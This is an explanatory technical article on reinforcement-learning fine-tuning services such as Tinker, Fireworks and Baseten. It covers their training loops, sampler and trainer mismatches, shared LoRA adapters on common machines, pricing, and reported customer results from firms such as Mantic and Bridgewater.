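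To train on the attempt, the program joins the conversation into one sequence. It gives the instructions and the replies ("Too high", "Too low") an advantage of zero, so the model doesn't learn to imitate them. Every token that the model wrote gets the advantage of the whole attempt. If two of four attempts find the number, all the guesses in those two get +0.5 and those in the other two get −0.5. A sensible first guess in a failed attempt therefore becomes less likely along with the bad ones. Over many attempts, sensible guesses turn up more often in the successes, so training makes them more likely on average.

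The same loop trains a coding agent if the customer replaces the number comparison with a function that runs a command in a sandbox and returns the output. It trains a research agent if the function queries a search engine instead. In either case, the model only produces tokens. Some of those tokens are commands, which the customer's program runs, and training makes the commands that lead to a reward more likely. The tools, the files they work on and the scoring rule stay on the customer's side. The provider receives the tokens the model reads and writes.

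Tinker's cookbook reduces an environment to two functions. One returns the opening prompt. The other takes the model's latest tokens and returns the reply, the reward and whether the task is over. Both use tokens instead of text because, as Thinking Machines Lab's *RL Environments* explains, the training code needs the exact tokens that the sampler drew. An environment can also include other models. In the cookbook's version of Twenty Questions, a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers the questions, and the model in training, which starts from the same Llama model, learns to ask them. *RL Training with Tinker (using Unified Trainer)*, a guide to the open-source training framework rLLM, describes a model that learns two roles at once. As solver it writes two solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, and as judge it assesses them. rLLM calculates the advantages for the two roles with different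 formulas. Tinker needs no change because it receives only the results.

Customers can also use environments from other sources. One Thinking Machines Lab recipe connects Tinker to the text-based environments on Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, many of them written by outside developers.

Zhang criticized this design because most developers write an agent as a program that exchanges ordinary chat messages with a model, and rewriting a large one, such as a commercial coding agent, as two token-level functions would be extremely difficult. Zhang works on Agent-lightning, a framework that leaves the agent's code unchanged. It puts an intermediary between the agent and Tinker. The intermediary accepts the agent's chat messages, passes them to Tinker as tokens and keeps a record for training.

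For a first test, Zhang asked a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to play a game in which it said it was a particular number. The reward was 1 if it agreed, −1 if it denied being the number and 0 otherwise. Before training, the model replied that it was "actually not 776". After three hours and 1,000 prompts, with four attempts at each, it almost always agreed. The task is trivial, but Zhang trained the agent, an ordinary chat program of about twenty lines, without converting it to Tinker's format.

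### What goes wrong at the boundary

A loop that runs in two places is slower than one that runs in a single data centre. Zhang's test had about 63 steps, and each took nearly three minutes. In each step the model wrote 64 replies of at most 32 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens, which is very little work for a GPU. Most of the time was probably spent waiting. Only eight attempts ran at a time, and each had to pass through several programs and a network connection.

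Training calls also have a delay, because Tinker trains several customers' adapters together on a shared pool of machines that works in fixed clock cycles. A cycle lasts about 10 seconds, according to *Async and Futures*, an older Thinking Machines Lab page. If a customer has no request waiting when a cycle starts, they miss that cycle.

If a program sends forward_backward and waits for the result before sending optim_step, each step uses three cycles, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood*. The result arrives just after the next cycle has begun, so the update has to wait for the one after that. A program that sends both requests together uses one cycle per step. At 10 seconds per cycle, 500 steps would take a little over four hours the first way and under an hour and a half the second, excluding sampling time.

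A customer can save more time by pipelining, or sending the next batch before the current one has finished. This is easy in supervised fine-tuning, where all the examples exist from the start. In reinforcement learning, the next batch is supposed to come from the updated model, so working ahead means training on answers from slightly older weights. The ratio in the loss then has to correct for a larger difference between the model that wrote the answers and the model being trained.

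Programmers also make the delays worse when they try to guard against them by cancelling slow requests and sending them again. Tinker's response times vary with the load. If a program cancels every request that takes longer than, say, a minute, and the service is so busy that they all take longer, a run that would have been slow makes no progress. The repeated requests also add to the load. Thinking Machines Lab advises customers to leave retries to its own software.

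A failed call to a training API can also go unnoticed, because the call immediately returns a placeholder and the program has to fetch the actual result later. If the program never fetches it, it never receives the error. Fireworks says this is the usual reason a run appears to do nothing.

#### Sampler and trainer disagree

In theory, p_new and p_old are equal until the first update, but they may differ slightly even when the weights are identical, because the sampling GPUs and the training GPUs do the arithmetic differently. Fireworks AI lists three sources of difference, including that the two sides may store numbers at different precision and may use different low-level routines, which round differently.

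The third source affects mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and choose them with a small calculation. A tiny numerical difference can change this choice, sending the token through different parts of the network and making the results diverge further. Fireworks records the choices made during sampling and repeats them during training. It also runs the same sequences through both systems and measures how much the probabilities differ.

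Thinking Machines Lab instead addresses the problem in the loss, with StableReinforce, which is still in alpha testing. It is designed for runs where the two copies have drifted apart, either through arithmetic or because sampling continued during an update. The company reports in *What's new* that StableReinforce kept runs stable in both situations in its own tests.

Customers can cause a mismatch themselves with an ordinary sampling setting. Suppose the program limits the sampler to the two most likely tokens, and each has a probability of 0.4. The sampler draws each of them half the time, so p_old is 0.5. The trainer calculates p_new over the whole vocabulary and gets 0.4. The ratio is 0.8, although the model hasn't changed. Baseten tells customers to pass the same cut-off to the trainer, and to sample without one when they use a custom loss, which doesn't receive the cut-off.

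#### Prompts in the wrong format

A chat model takes a conversation in a fixed layout, with special markers that show where each speaker begins and ends. The layout differs between model families. An ordinary chat service adds the markers for its users. With a training API, the customer's program has to add them, usually with a renderer, which is software that turns messages into tokens and the model's tokens back into messages.

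The most harmful mistake is converting the conversation to text and back into tokens between turns, because the tokens can change even when the text doesn't. Suppose the model writes "output" as two tokens, "out" and "put". The program converts them to text to look for a command, adds the command's result, and converts the entire conversation back into tokens for the next turn. If "output" becomes a single token, training adjusts the probability of a token that the model never generated. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* describes this error as breaking the mathematics without stopping the program, until a later step fails because two lists of numbers have different lengths.

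The solution is to keep the model's own tokens and add only the new ones. Prime Intellect published a library that does this in May 2026, described in *renderers* (2026), and credits Tinker's cookbook with popularising the approach. On PyPI, the public index of Python software, the library's developers report six different failures of this type in their own production systems. They trace all six to a mismatch between the sampling software's version of the prompt and the training software's version.

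### Tinker from private beta to first anniversary

Tinker was the first product of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. It opened on 1 October 2025 as a free private test with a waiting list (Crouse, *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*, 2025). Zhang joined the list on the first day and got access on 17 October.

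The first customers were mostly researchers. According to Thinking Machines Lab's launch announcement, a Princeton team trained models to prove theorems, a Stanford chemistry group trained one on chemical reasoning, and a Berkeley group tried its own training loop for agents that use tools over many turns. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, used reinforcement learning on tasks from AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their operators.

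On 12 December 2025, Thinking Machines Lab ended the waiting list and added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and two models that accept images. Customers could now sample from a model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, even while it was still training. A month earlier, Zhang had to write a similar adapter by hand.

Tinker began with fourteen text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. By its anniversary post of 15 October 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had added more than twenty others. In July 2026 it also added its own model, Inkling, which accepts sound. At the anniversary the largest model had 1 trillion parameters, but the company's *Models & Pricing* now includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion.

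On 12 June 2026, the company retired nineteen of its earlier models, including six Llama models and Kimi K2 Thinking, which had been on Tinker for only six months. No Llama model remains on the list. Customers who had trained adapters on the retired models could no longer train or run those adapters on Tinker. OpenAI's customers had the same problem with o4-mini, but Tinker's customers could take their adapters elsewhere.

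Thinking Machines Lab says its first customers were researchers who already knew how to train models and didn't want to manage GPUs. Companies followed, and the lab shifted its attention towards speed, security and running finished models in production to meet their demands.

### Fireworks and other training APIs

Fireworks built its Training API to be compatible with Tinker's. The example code in Fireworks' *Introduction*, written while the service was in private preview, loads Tinker's software library and uses its format for training examples. Fireworks also publishes a migration guide for customers who already have a training loop written for Tinker. Switching takes some work, since the guide covers differences in set-up, data types, sampling and checkpoints.

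Fireworks offers the API in two forms. In serverless training, as with Tinker, customers share a pool of machines, train LoRA adapters and pay per token. Dedicated training gives a customer separate GPUs and is the only form that allows full-parameter training. At launch, dedicated training required a consultation with Fireworks' staff, but customers can now set it up themselves.

Full-parameter training requires sending far more data to the sampling GPUs after each update than adapter training does. Fireworks sends only the compressed difference between the old and new weights, which reduces the traffic by up to a factor of ten, and loads it into the sampling system without a restart. By default, rollouts continue while the weights are updated, as they did in INTELLECT-3's training, but customers can switch this off if they want each attempt to come from a single version of the model.

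Baseten's service, Loops, has the same forward_backward and optim_step calls as Tinker, and it offers the PPO, CISPO and DRO losses under the same names. It also has a built-in loss, still in beta, for pairs of better and worse answers. Tinker's customers write a custom function for this. Not every loss works with every model. For example, the long-context version of GLM 5.3 doesn't support supervised fine-tuning with the standard loss.

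Prime Intellect's *The Environment Model* describes a service in which a program called the orchestrator does what the customer's script does under Tinker. It picks prompts from the environment's dataset, runs the turns and tool calls, scores each attempt, assembles the training batches and passes new weights to the sampler. The customer launches a run with an environment, which contains the tasks, the replies and the scoring rules, and doesn't have to write the training loop. This is close to a managed service, but the environment can include tools and many turns, which OpenAI's public service never supported.

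## How do customers share the same machines, and what does a run cost?

The provider keeps one frozen base model loaded, gives each customer a small LoRA adapter, and works on one customer's job while another's is waiting. This avoids most of the expense of giving each customer a private copy of a large model, which would require a separate group of GPUs that would sit idle for much of every run.

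### One base model, many adapters

A model's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, and full-parameter training changes all of them. LoRA leaves this matrix, W, as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The customer chooses r, the rank. Tinker's default is 32, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*. At that rank B and A contain 131,072 numbers each, so the adapter has 262,144 parameters, about 1.6 per cent of the 16.8 million in W.

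LoRA also reduces the memory needed for training. For sampling, a GPU can store each weight in two bytes. Training a weight usually takes about 16 bytes: four for a more precise copy of the weight, four for its gradient and eight for two running averages that the update rule uses. Full training of the example matrix therefore needs about 268 megabytes, compared with 34 for sampling. With LoRA, the frozen matrix still takes 34 megabytes, and each customer's adapter adds about 4. These figures leave out the intermediate results of the calculation, but they agree with Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which says that full training needs roughly ten times as many GPUs as sampling, while LoRA needs only slightly more than sampling.

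Customers can also share the arithmetic. *OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026), an open design for a service like Tinker, describes how a sampling GPU could multiply all customers' tokens by W in one batch, then sort the tokens by adapter, compute each customer's small correction and add it to the result. In the example matrix, the shared multiplication is 64 times as much work as the correction, so nearly all the work runs in one large batch, which suits a GPU much better than many small ones.

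Adapters also speed up the transfer of new weights to the sampling GPUs. Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026), a system with an interface compatible with Tinker's, keeps the base model loaded on both the training and sampling GPUs and sends only the adapter after each update. In Mind Lab's tests, this made the transfer step 18.3 times faster for a model with 4 billion parameters and 2.85 times faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. A training GPU can also switch customers without reloading the base model. It stores the first customer's adapter, running averages and unused rollouts, then loads the next customer's.

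### Filling the idle time

Sampling GPUs, like training GPUs, sit idle during parts of reinforcement learning. They wait for new weights, and both groups may wait for a tool. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings from training an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software on 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs. An average step took 366 seconds, of which generating text took 54 per cent, updating the model 23 per cent and starting the sandboxes 15 per cent. GPUs used only for updates would therefore have been idle for more than three quarters of the average step. When sandboxes failed to start in time, the average step took 513 seconds. This happened in about one in ten steps of the production runs that the paper describes.

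A grader with its own GPUs can waste even more. Gao and colleagues reserved four of the 32 GPUs for a judge model and found them busy only 7.4 per cent of the time. In their tests, moving the judge to a shared pool that grows and shrinks with demand raised its GPU use from 6 to 88 per cent and halved the rollout time per step.

A single customer can reduce the waiting by sampling continuously, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3, but then some answers come from out-of-date weights. A provider with several customers can instead fill one job's waiting time with other customers' work, an approach that Yu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested at Huawei's Canadian research arm in *MARLAAS*. While one customer's job waits for a search engine, the GPUs generate answers for a second customer and update the adapter of a third. Each job still trains only on answers from its own latest weights.

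The system, MARLaaS (multi-tenant asynchronous reinforcement learning as a service), uses its sampling chips for all jobs at once, in mixed batches, because sampling and tool use take 10 to 100 times as long as updates. Finished rollouts go into a single queue. The training chips take one job's batch at a time, update that job's adapter and release it for the next round of sampling. Before admitting a new job, the system estimates how much memory its unfinished answers will occupy and checks that the total stays within a set budget.

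Yu and colleagues ran ten copies of one training task, each for 100 steps. In the task, a Qwen model answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to five times. The team used one or two machines with 16 Huawei Ascend chips each and compared four ways of scheduling the work. The table gives the hours needed to finish all ten copies.

| Schedule | 0.6 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
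| One job at a time, separate chips for sampling and training | 18.33 | 24.48 | 25.13 |
| One job at a time, all chips switching between the two | 10.64 | 12.70 | 17.98 |
| Ten jobs together, each stage waiting for the slowest job | 6.07 | 16.21 | 18.89 |
| MARLaaS | 3.42 | 3.72 | 9.87 |

The paper's headline figure, 85 per cent less time, compares MARLaaS with the slowest alternative on the 14-billion-parameter model, where the time fell from 24.48 to 3.72 hours. Compared with the best alternative for each model, MARLaaS took 71 per cent less time on the 14-billion model and about 45 per cent less on the other two. That is still a large gain, and the second schedule in the table is idealised, because Yu and colleagues assumed that chips could switch between sampling and training instantly.

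The other headline figure, 4.3 times better use of the chips, also needs care because it comes from the smallest model, where average use rose from 1.56 to 6.67 per cent. MARLaaS never got above 9 per cent in this test, although it reached 23 per cent on competition mathematics, a task without a search tool. The chips were still idle most of the time, so providers could still lower their costs considerably.

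MARLaaS handled up to 32 jobs at once, but only in a test with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and school mathematics. Most of the gain came from the first four jobs. After that, jobs competed for memory and queued for the single training engine. Ten copies of one task are also easier to run together than the mix of tasks real customers would submit. When Yu and colleagues trained three different tasks together and made them wait for each other, the fastest spent 23 seconds on its rollouts and then waited 60 seconds. MARLaaS should solve this problem. Testing the full system on such a mix would give better evidence about a commercial service than testing it on ten identical jobs.

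Other systems, including Tinker, share the training stage too. *JoyNexus* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for models that control robots, which also groups customers whose data begin in a compatible format so that one pass through the shared model serves all of them. Only the small parts specific to each robot run separately.

### What the customer gives up

Customers who share machines usually have to train adapters, because they can't change base model weights that other customers are using. The service may also limit the adapter itself. MinT, for example, sets a maximum rank for each group of machines and lists the layers that adapters may cover.

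Customers also lose some control over speed. On Tinker, a small batch takes as long per step as a large one because customers share clock cycles. Thinking Machines Lab charges only for the computing each customer uses, so the delay doesn't raise the bill. With MARLaaS, a new job starts sooner than it would in a queue behind other customers' runs, but each step takes somewhat longer than on private machines.

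Sharing also limits which base models customers can choose. To save money by sharing machines, a provider has to keep the model loaded, so a model with few users is expensive to offer. This is probably part of the reason Tinker retires models so quickly, though Thinking Machines Lab may also want its customers on newer ones.

### Can an adapter learn as much as full training?

For reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, the evidence suggests that training an adapter can work as well as training the full model. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems, trying many learning rates (the size of each update) for both methods. Both reached the same peak accuracy, within measurement noise, even when the adapter had a rank of 1. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and harder problems, the two methods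 had nearly identical learning curves and did about equally well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which wasn't in the training data.

The company explains this with a rough calculation. A reward that can only be right or wrong conveys at most one bit of information per answer, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each gives the model at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the Llama model has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times as many. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of an example answer carries information, so a large dataset can contain more than the adapter can store. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA does worse than full training when this happens. LoRA also did worse in some supervised tests with large batches, and when the adapter covered only the attention layers.

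People who switch from full training to LoRA without raising the learning rate often wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly. In these experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training, and the *LoRA Primer* advises 20 to 100 times.

Thinking Machines Lab sells only adapter training, so independent results matter here. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full training when a 7-billion-parameter Llama model learned from human preferences. *SRPO* (2026) trains the model with feedback on every token instead of one reward per answer, and its rank-128 adapter reached 97.8 per cent of full training's accuracy on the 2024 AIME. By the information argument, an adapter should have less spare capacity when feedback is that dense. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization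 for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) says LoRA matches full training "in certain cases" and that its behaviour is less well understood under reinforcement learning than under supervised training.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer answering one question at a time. Mind Lab has used reinforcement learning to train adapters on a model with 235 billion parameters and, for a number puzzle, on one with about a trillion. Those runs show that the method works at that scale, but not that it matches full training. The question remains open for long tasks with tools on very large models.

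Fireworks offers full-parameter training on dedicated GPUs. While the feature was in private preview, the company advised customers to start with LoRA and move to full training only when the adapter stopped improving. This advice is somewhat credible because Fireworks sells both.

LoRA also needs less arithmetic. For each matrix, full training does one multiplication to produce the output, one to pass the error backwards and one to work out how each weight should change. Using an adapter removes most of the third. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab result, puts LoRA's total at about 67 per cent of the computing for full training.

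### How providers charge

The main pricing methods differ in who pays for idle GPUs. A customer who rents GPUs by the hour pays for every idle minute. Sun and colleagues argue that this is poor value for short or irregular jobs, because the GPUs go unused while data loads or simulators run. Fireworks AI's managed service took the same approach to pricing, and its *Cost Estimator* started from the number of GPUs each base model needed, such as eight Nvidia B200s for Kimi K2.5.

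OpenAI charged $100 for each hour its o4-mini service spent on training. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, billable time covered sampling answers, grading them, updating the model and running validation, but not file checks, queues, set-up or safety tests. A job that took six hours might therefore have only four billable hours and cost $400. If a run failed because of an error by OpenAI, the customer paid only for work up to the last checkpoint.

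Under this method a slow grader costs money even if it does very little computing. OpenAI warned that grading with a reasoning model could take ten times as long as with an ordinary one. It also billed the grader's tokens separately, so the customer paid for both the grading time and the tokens.

Tinker charges by the token, at separate rates for reading a prompt, generating an answer and training. A customer whose grader takes an hour pays Tinker nothing for that hour, because other customers can use the GPUs in the meantime. The rates depend on how many parameters a model uses for each token, not on its total size. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token, and a million generated tokens cost $1.00. Qwen3.8-27B uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, and a million generated tokens cost about $5.60.

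Prices per token can still be high for small models. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as the raw GPU time for models a customer could run alone, but is cheap for occasional experiments and large mixture-of-experts models. Huynh writes for Beam, a cloud company (unrelated to Reflection's model) that competes for this kind of work. Still, one would expect this pattern, because a small model can keep one rented GPU busy, whereas a very large one needs many GPUs that a single customer would struggle to fill.

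### The price of one run

OpenAI's log of the 20-step job lets us calculate a real bill. Step 10 lasted 731.5 seconds, all of it billable.

| Part of the step | Seconds | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 227 | $6.30 |
| Updating the model | 402 | $11.18 |
| Validation | 102 | $2.82 |
| Whole step | 731.5 | $20.32 |

At that rate, 20 steps would cost about $406. Validation doesn't have to run at every step, and without it the total would be closer to $350. The GPT-4o grader read and wrote about 198,000 tokens in step 10. Even at $10 per million tokens, grading would add only about $2 a step.

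The same log can be used to estimate the cost of a similar run on Tinker. The model wrote about 1.7 million tokens in the step, across roughly 500 answers. If each prompt was 300 tokens long (the log doesn't record the length), the customer would pay to read 0.15 million tokens, generate 1.7 million and train on all 1.85 million. The table uses prices from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*.

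| Base model | Reading, per million tokens | Generating | Training | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | $0.18 | $0.45 | $0.396 | $1.52 | $30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.33 | $0.84 | $0.737 | $2.84 | $57 |
| Inkling 2 Small | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $4.52 | $90 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $1.65 | $7.50 | $6.60 | $25.21 | $504 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 | $102.60 | $2,052 |

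These totals leave out validation, checkpoint storage and the grader. With gpt-oss-120b, a GPT-4o judge could cost nearly as much as the training. The models' answers would also differ in length from o4-mini's. The $57 run is therefore not equivalent to the $406 one, and the Tinker customer also has to write and run the training loop.

Both are expensive compared with supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't generate answers. Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, a test by the software company TensorZero, found that OpenAI's reinforcement jobs cost 100 to 700 times as much as supervised ones on equivalent data. A set-up mistake can therefore be costly. Microsoft automatically pauses a job when training and grading together reach $5,000. The customer can then use the latest checkpoint or resume the job, but a resumed job has no further spending limit.

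Training on agent tasks costs far more than training on single answers, because the model rereads the whole conversation on every turn. Suppose a coding agent works for 50 turns, each adding 400 tokens from the model and 600 from its tools. The finished attempt is 50,000 tokens long, but the model reads about 1.2 million tokens over the 50 turns. Tinker charges a fifth of its usual reading price for text still in its cache. On gpt-oss-120b, whose training price rises to $2.33 per million tokens for attempts of this length, one attempt would cost about $0.22 if the cache worked perfectly and $0.54 if it never did. A step of 500 attempts would cost between $111 and $269, compared with less than $3 for the questionnaire, and 20 steps would cost between about $2,200 and $5,400, not including sandboxes.

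## How much have customers' models improved?

Most customers who have published results improved a great deal on their base model. Fewer compared the trained model with the best general models of the day, and those who did reported smaller leads. Almost all the figures come from companies that sold the training or paid for it.

### OpenAI's first customers

When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini to developers in 2025, it publicised results from companies that had tried the service early. VentureBeat listed these six.

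| Customer | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Accordance AI | Tax analysis | 39 per cent better accuracy |
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning diagnosis codes to medical records | 12 points above physicians |
| Harvey | Finding citations in legal documents | F1 up 20 per cent, accuracy equal to GPT-4o's, faster answers |
| Milo | Scheduling | 25 points more correct on complex cases |
| Runloop | Writing code for Stripe's payment service | 12 per cent better |
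| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 up from 86 to 90 per cent |

SafetyKit's result is the easiest to interpret because it includes F1 scores from before and after fine-tuning. F1 falls when a model misses items it should have found and when it flags items it should have left alone. SafetyKit's score rose from 86 to 90 out of 100, a useful but not dramatic gain for a moderation service.

The other figures are harder to interpret. Accordance's 39 per cent improvement was reported without a starting score, so a model that began at 50 per cent could have risen to 69.5 or to 89. Ambience compared its model with physicians, so its 12-point figure doesn't show how much training improved the model. Harvey's trained model only matched the older GPT-4o, though it was faster. OpenAI also chose which customers to present.

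### Mantic's forecasting model

Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, has given a much fuller account of its work on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (March 2026) describes how Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b to estimate the probability that an event will happen before a given date.

Mantic used a language model to generate about 10,000 yes-or-no questions about events between August 2024 and December 2025. Mantic knew the outcomes, which all came after the base model's knowledge cutoff.

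Mantic's system works in two stages. Research agents look for relevant information and summarise it in a prompt. For a question about whether the United States will attack Venezuela, they might find reports of a military build-up in the Caribbean. Another model then reads the prompt and makes the forecast. Mantic trained only this forecasting model. Before training, Mantic ran the research once for each question and stored the prompts, so the training loop needed no search tools.

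The forecasting model describes several scenarios, estimates when the event would happen in each, and gives each scenario a weight. Mantic's software combines them into one curve and reads off the probability that the event happens before the date in the question.

#### The reward

Mantic based the reward on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. This rule favours honest forecasts. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.21 on average, and one of 90 per cent scores 0.25.

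Scoring forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome also favours honest forecasts, but Mantic found training less stable with it. Mantic suggests this is because the logarithmic loss has no limit, while a Brier loss can never exceed 1. When an event happens, the logarithmic loss is 4.6 for a forecast of 1 per cent and 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1 per cent.

The model made eight forecasts for each question. Mantic left out the rescaling step of Group Relative Policy Optimization, which divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards in the group. That step does harm here because it can push forecasts away from the true probability. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 per cent and the eight forecasts all lie close to 70. If the event happens, a forecast one point higher than the rest gets a reward about 0.006 higher. If it doesn't, the higher forecast gets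 a reward about 0.014 lower. Over ten such questions, seven gains of 0.006 cancel three losses of 0.014, so training doesn't push the forecast either way. Dividing by the spread makes every gain and every loss the same size. The seven gains then outweigh the three losses, and training pushes the forecast towards 100 per cent. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, by a developer who has trained similar models, also advises leaving this step out.

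#### The results

Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. For yes-or-no questions, the tournament's score works out as

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability that would produce it if the forecaster gave the true outcome the same probability every time.

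| Forecaster | Average score | Equivalent probability on the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent on every question | 0 | 50% |
| 18.8 per cent on every question, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament | 22.3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 38.6 | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 45.8 | 69% |

Before training, gpt-oss-120b scored below every frontier model (the strongest general models of the time) in Mantic's comparison. After training, it scored marginally above the best of them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Further training did not improve it more.

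Mantic also trained the model without the research prompts and scenario tools. The model gained only 3 points, compared with 7 in the full set-up, and never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with research and tools. Adding research and tools therefore improved the untrained model more than training alone did.

The trained model was also useful in combination with the frontier models because it made different mistakes. The best average of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, so combining those two helped little. Removing Grok 4 from the mix lowered the score most, followed by removing the trained model.

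One weakness of the study is that its training questions run to the end of 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of that year. A model rewarded for correct forecasts about the autumn might pick up hints about the spring, for example that a certain minister was still in office. The frontier models in the comparison had no such hints, because their knowledge ended before the tournament began. A reward carries little information about any one event, so the effect is probably small. But the lead over Gemini 3 Pro was also small, and Mantic does not report checking for this problem.

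### Fable 5.2's accuracy at a fifteenth of the cost

In November 2026 Mantic described a more ambitious run in *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines Lab. Mantic trained Inkling 2 Small to do the research and make the forecast in a single rollout.

The model's search tools could return only information available on the date of the question, so that the model couldn't look up the answer. The run would have taken about nine years at the speeds outside data services allow, so Mantic copied the sources, including 1.32 terabytes of text from Wikipedia's revision history, into its own databases.

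Good questions were also scarce. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved in 2026 on Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, but about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates and questions about sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices and trivia. Mantic therefore generated 45,000 more from news reports.

Mantic also changed the reward. A single outcome is a poor measure of a forecast's quality because a bad forecast can get lucky. In Mantic's simulation, an overconfident forecast beat a well-calibrated one 60 per cent of the time, although it did worse on average. To reduce this noise, Mantic combined the score for the actual outcome with a score against a reference forecast, produced by running several frontier models on the same question. The trained model therefore learned partly from frontier models, and was later measured against models of the same kind.

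On 200 numerical questions that Mantic had kept out of training, the model was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 at its medium effort setting, and each forecast cost one fifteenth as much. The lower cost let Mantic make 100,000 forecasts about the companies in the S&P 500 share index under 50 economic and political scenarios.

### Bridgewater's document filter

For the hedge fund Bridgewater, the right answers existed only in the judgment of its own investors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from June 2026, covers six tasks that involve sorting and trimming documents, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor and finding where an email turns into boilerplate.

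Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, and the models it trained on them did badly because many of the labels were wrong. To avoid the expense of having its own investors recheck everything, Bridgewater trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the investors only the cases where the model and the label disagreed. It then trained Qwen3-235B on Tinker with the corrected data and tested it on separate documents.

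| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, simple instructions | about 50% |
| Best frontier model, instructions written by experts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after Bridgewater's full recipe | 84.7% |

The rise from 44.8 to 84.7 per cent overstates the effect of training, because better instructions alone had lifted the frontier models from about 50 per cent to the mid-70s. A fairer measure is the trained model's 6.5-point lead over the best frontier model, or about 30 per cent fewer mistakes. The trained model also cost 13.8 times less to run per task.

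A standard recipe would not have beaten the best frontier model. Bridgewater made three main changes to it. Each batch contained only one of the six tasks, and the tasks alternated between batches. Bridgewater replaced the basic importance-sampling loss with a version of the CISPO loss that had different upper and lower limits. It also added a reward penalty for drifting too far from a teacher model, the best checkpoint so far. Removing any one of these changes lowered accuracy to between 72 and 75 per cent. A managed service would not have let Bridgewater change the batches or the loss, so this result depended on a training API and people who knew what to change.

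The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the numbers come from the two companies' own evaluation. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* adds that both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and that the correct answers depended on Bridgewater's private workflows. That dependence limits what the test shows about general financial ability, but it is also why a company would train its own model. Bridgewater wanted a model that agreed with its investors, and a general model could not have learned to do that from public data.

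### Comparisons that favour the trained model

A trained model looks better when it is compared with a weak one. Fireworks AI reports that Vercel, which makes a tool for building websites, used reinforcement learning to train a model that corrects errors in code as the tool writes it. The model's output was free of errors 93 per cent of the time. Vercel's technology chief compared this with 62 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, and Fireworks was still using the comparison in 2026. Vercel's model is about 40 times faster than the one it replaced. It may well beat newer rivals too, but the 31-point gap over Sonnet 3.5 is weak evidence of that.

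Fireworks' supervised fine-tuning results have a similar problem. On a task that routes customer-support tickets to the right department, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 80.9 per cent, Google's Gemini Flash 71.9 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 61.5. Flash and Haiku are their makers' cheaper models. The comparison is sensible for a company choosing an inexpensive model, but it doesn't show whether a stronger general model would have done better.

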